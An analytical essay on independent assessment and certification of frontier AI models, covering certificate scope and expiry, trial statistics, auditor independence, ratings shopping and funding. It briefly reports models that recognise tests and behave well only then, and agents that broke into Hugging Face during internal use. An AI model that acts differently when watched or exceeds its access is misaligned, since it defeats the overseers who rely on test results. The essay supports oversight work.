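The entry on refused access does the most to prevent the certificate from being misleading. In the example, readers learn from it that the monitor may raise alerts nobody reads. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Similarly, financial auditors must qualify their opinion or decline to give one if they cannot get enough evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will list the questions it could not assess in its reports on OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot ask it to redact a finding just for being unfavourable.

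It matters which version a certificate covers, because a model can do harm long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A certificate for a released model therefore should not imply anything about earlier versions that employees used.

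One expiry date rarely suits a whole certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring a model's behaviour continuously. An assessor might treat its finding that the safety staff can block a release as valid for a year, but a test result as valid for only a month.

Some changes should end the certificate sooner, and it is better to define these as events that an outsider can date, such as a new model or a new tool. A clause about "significant" changes would invite argument, because there is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be. A developer may be slow to announce these events, but outsiders can detect some of them. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool for detecting changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface. It would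 not help with systems used only internally.

If every update made a certificate lapse, a developer that updates its systems every week would rarely hold a valid one. The assessor could instead restore the affected finding after a short retest and require a full examination only for larger changes.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose an AI agent gets 300 independent chances to misuse a password and never does. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The assessor can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials.

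Confidence of 95 per cent means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test at most about 5 times in 100. The chance that a passing agent's failure rate is below 1 per cent may be higher or lower than 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common bad agents are.

A limit of 1 per cent is weak for a system in heavy use. If the agent had 100,000 chances a day to misuse a password, it could do so nearly 1,000 times a day without contradicting the test result. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would still do so about 10 times a day, and an attacker who could repeat a request 10,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

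Assessors seldom have time for 30,000 trials. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If each trial takes an hour and the assessor can run 50 at once, 300 trials take 6 hours and 30,000 take 25 days.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The developer may then correct the fault and ask for a retest. A second run without failures on the same 300 trials is weak evidence, because the developer could have fixed only those cases.

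The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. An assessor might write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times to get 300 trials. If the agent responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the assessor has in effect run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 9.5 per cent. Most tests probably fall between this case and full independence, so the certificate should give the number of scenarios as well as the number of trials.

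Unrepresentative tests can do as much damage. Suppose 5 per cent of real sessions involve a tool that the assessor never tested. The clean run puts no upper limit on the failure rate in those sessions, so the agent might fail in all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be almost 6 per cent.

More trials do not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. If it recognises 270 of the 300 trials, only 30 are informative, and the assessor doesn't know which. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, as NPR reported, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more optimistic about one part of the problem, and told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

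An assessor can reduce these problems by drawing a random sample of records from real use. Random selection makes the sample representative, and there was no staged test for the model to recognise. If the assessor checks 3,000 sessions and finds no misuse, it can put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 sessions. But most real sessions offer no opportunity for serious harm, and a well-hidden failure may leave nothing in the record, so staged tests are still necessary for rare dangers.

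### Fear of losing access

In October 2026 Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, who might otherwise not want to work with them again, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, has heard the same from evaluators who want developers to let them back in. Speaking to Jefferson Public Radio, she asked what evaluators avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

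METR faces this pressure even though it takes no money from developers. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. NPR adds that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. A rule against payments would not cover any of this. Bak-Coleman similarly complains that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on a current evaluation.

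It is hard to tell how much effect the pressure has. It has not stopped METR from publishing serious objections to Anthropic's evidence. It probably has more influence over tone, which doubts reach the summary, and which subjects an assessor asks to examine. None of these effects would look like a false statement to a reader.

### Shopping for the kindest verdict

A developer can also get a better result without pressuring anyone, by asking several assessors and publishing the most favorable assessment. Banks did this before 2008 with bonds built from bundles of mortgages. They showed a planned bond to several credit-rating agencies, and an agency generally earned its full fee only if the bank chose it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake.

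Shopping distorts results even when every assessor is honest. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If five assessors each run that test separately, the chance that at least one finds no failures is about 22 per cent. A developer that publishes only that assessor's report misleads its customers. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that shopping inflates ratings more when assets are complex, because honest ratings of complex assets differ more. Assessors of AI have no common method, so their honest results may differ even more than credit ratings did.

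In June 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the three largest rating agencies. The agencies would charge banks for a first review whether or not the banks then chose them, and would disclose which bonds banks had submitted to them, so that investors could see when a bank had asked an agency and then gone elsewhere. AI assessors could copy the disclosure rule by announcing every engagement when it begins. The example certificate includes an entry on earlier assessments for the same reason.

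People outside the companies can't easily tell whether frontier developers already look for assessors likely to give them favorable verdicts, because a confidential contract would hide it. One contract seen by Reuters bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers have few assessors to choose from for now, which limits the practice, but that limit will weaken as the field grows.

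### What certifiers choose to reveal

An assessor that charges fees has its own reasons to publish little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a certifier that has no competitors and can discover each seller's quality. The certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a seller meets a minimum standard.

The five developers from the earlier disclosure example, with qualities of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, illustrate this. Suppose customers value any developer without a certificate at 2. If the certifier reveals exact quality and charges 4, the best three developers gain enough to pay, and it earns 12, the most it can earn at any price. If it instead gives all five the same certificate, which reveals nothing about their quality, customers value each holder at the average of 6. Each developer then gains 4 from the certificate,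 so the certifier can charge each of them 4 and earn 20.

The best developer loses from this and would prefer a certificate that shows its quality of 10. A rival certifier could offer one, and Lizzeri finds that competition can lead to full disclosure. But *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, the third-largest credit rating agency, gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Competition probably helps when customers read the details and buy accordingly, and hurts when the seller picks the certifier and customers look only at the grade.

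Certifiers also decide whether to reveal that an applicant failed. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, modelled sellers who want a high rating but fear the stigma of rejection. Under some conditions, these sellers apply first to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then to an easier one if they are rejected.

Suppose a certificate from a demanding assessor is worth 10 to a developer, a certificate from an easier assessor is worth 5, and a publicly known failure leaves the developer with 1. The developer is sure to pass the easier assessment and has a 40 per cent chance of passing the demanding one. If failures are public, trying the demanding assessor is worth 4.6 on average (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1), less than the 5 from the easier one, so the developer goes straight to the easier assessor. If failures stay confidential, the developer can try the demanding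 assessor first and use the easier one if it fails, which is worth 7 on average (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5).

Keeping failed assessments confidential brings more developers to demanding assessors, but it leaves customers unable to tell whether a developer with an easier certificate has already failed a harder assessment. This is acceptable for a developer's first assessment, when its lawyers might otherwise forbid the attempt and neither side knows how well the process works, but not for later ones. The assessor could keep the first result private for six months while the developer fixes any problems, then carry out a second assessment and publish the result, pass or fail. The assessor should report any serious danger to the public to a government immediately, and the contract should allow this.

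### Who pays and who chooses

Assessors' funding has grown faster than their staff. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models' performance in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the whole field probably employed only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI.

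| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Pressure that remains | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Future fees and access | Invites shopping |
| Pooled fund pays | The fund | Future access, unless the developer has to admit whoever the fund sends | Developers may control the fund |
| State assigns | Officials | Little, if the law also compels access | Needs a law and expert officials |
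| Several assessors with equal access | Developer | Less, because one may report what another omits | Uses scarce staff and exposes more secrets |
| Assessor refuses payment | Developer | Future access and donors' interests | Depends on donations |

Direct payment is the quickest way to start, and Anthropic has chosen it for Accenture's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. An assessor that earned all its fees in equal shares from five frontier developers would get 20 per cent from each, so it would need other customers to stay under either threshold.

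Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each of the top companies would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. A $10 million contribution could pay for up to ten assessments at the moderate level of assurance, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more each.

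The plan handles fees well but has two problems. It relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, for its first money, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who sits on its board. It would also rotate assessors after a set period to stop them becoming too close to one developer, which has a real drawback in this field. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports for a year before it got its current access, and a new team would have to learn the systems again.

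If the state assigned auditors, developers could not choose their own. The experts who advised California in November suggested that the state consider this, CalMatters reports. They also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to support a public computing programme. The surcharge seems unwise while assessments are voluntary, since it would make each one more expensive. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a broader objection, telling Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would instead prevent testing that is just for show.

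The United States considered assigning credit rating agencies too. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign them to new structured bonds. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, to be made after a study, and the commission never created the board.

The best evidence for assignment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. The changes were all introduced together,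 so the experiment does not show how much assignment alone achieved. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than an AI assessor's judgement, with which a second team might honestly disagree.

If several assessors have equal access, as the evaluators' September letter proposes, an assessor that softens its report risks embarrassment when another publishes a franker one. This deterrent works only if every assessor can publish, since a developer that could block publication would have more reports to choose from. There may also be too few staff. Five developers each hosting three teams of six would need 90 people, a large share of the field.

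Refusing payment is the only remedy an assessor can adopt by itself. METR is funded mainly by donations and cannot accept any made by or at the direction of frontier AI companies' employees. Donors can still have interests of their own. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman sees such connections as evidence that the industry and its evaluators are too closely tied. This connection is indirect, and METR's record of criticising Anthropic counts against that concern, but the certificate should still disclose the connection to customers.

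A pooled fund combined with assignment and rechecking would address the most serious conflicts of interest. Assignment needs a law that makes developers admit the assigned assessor, because assessors will still feel soft pressure to please developers who can refuse them. Until there is such a law, announcing every engagement at the start takes almost no effort and makes it harder for developers to hide that they shopped around for a lenient assessor.

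### False reassurance or no check

Even an honest early certificate may do harm if people trust it too readily. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the best-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and doubtful sites had the most to gain from it. People also tend to assume that a certifier checked whatever worries them. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier had examined the company's procedures but not tested the silicone.

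A certificate can increase total harm even if the assessment makes the model safer. Suppose 100 businesses would use a model without a certificate and 150 would use it with one. If the assessor finds faults that cause a fifth of the harm, and the developer fixes them, total harm still rises by 20 per cent (150 × 0.8 = 120). The faults would have to cause a third of the harm for the total to stay the same. This calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra use, which may be large, but it shows why an assessor should worry about how people use its verdict.

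Developers are not waiting for certification, which weakens the argument that assessors should wait. They release models without certificates and use others internally, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If assessors wait for a sound standard, customers have only the developers' own statements and whatever outsiders can learn from public products. Assessors can also do some good even if nobody trusts their certificates. For example, METR's follow-up question about training led Anthropic to correct a mistake in its report.

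The danger of an early certificate depends largely on what would happen without it. If the developer would release the model anyway, a narrow and short-lived certificate gives customers information they would otherwise lack. If a hospital would refuse the model without a certificate, or a court would hold the developer liable, a weak certificate removes that protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make things worse for almost everyone. Under California's rule, an audit is relevant but not conclusive in court, which is about as much legal weight as an early certificate can justify. Assessors can also protect readers by writing contracts that forbid developers to advertise the verdict without its expiry date and the list of what the assessor could not see.
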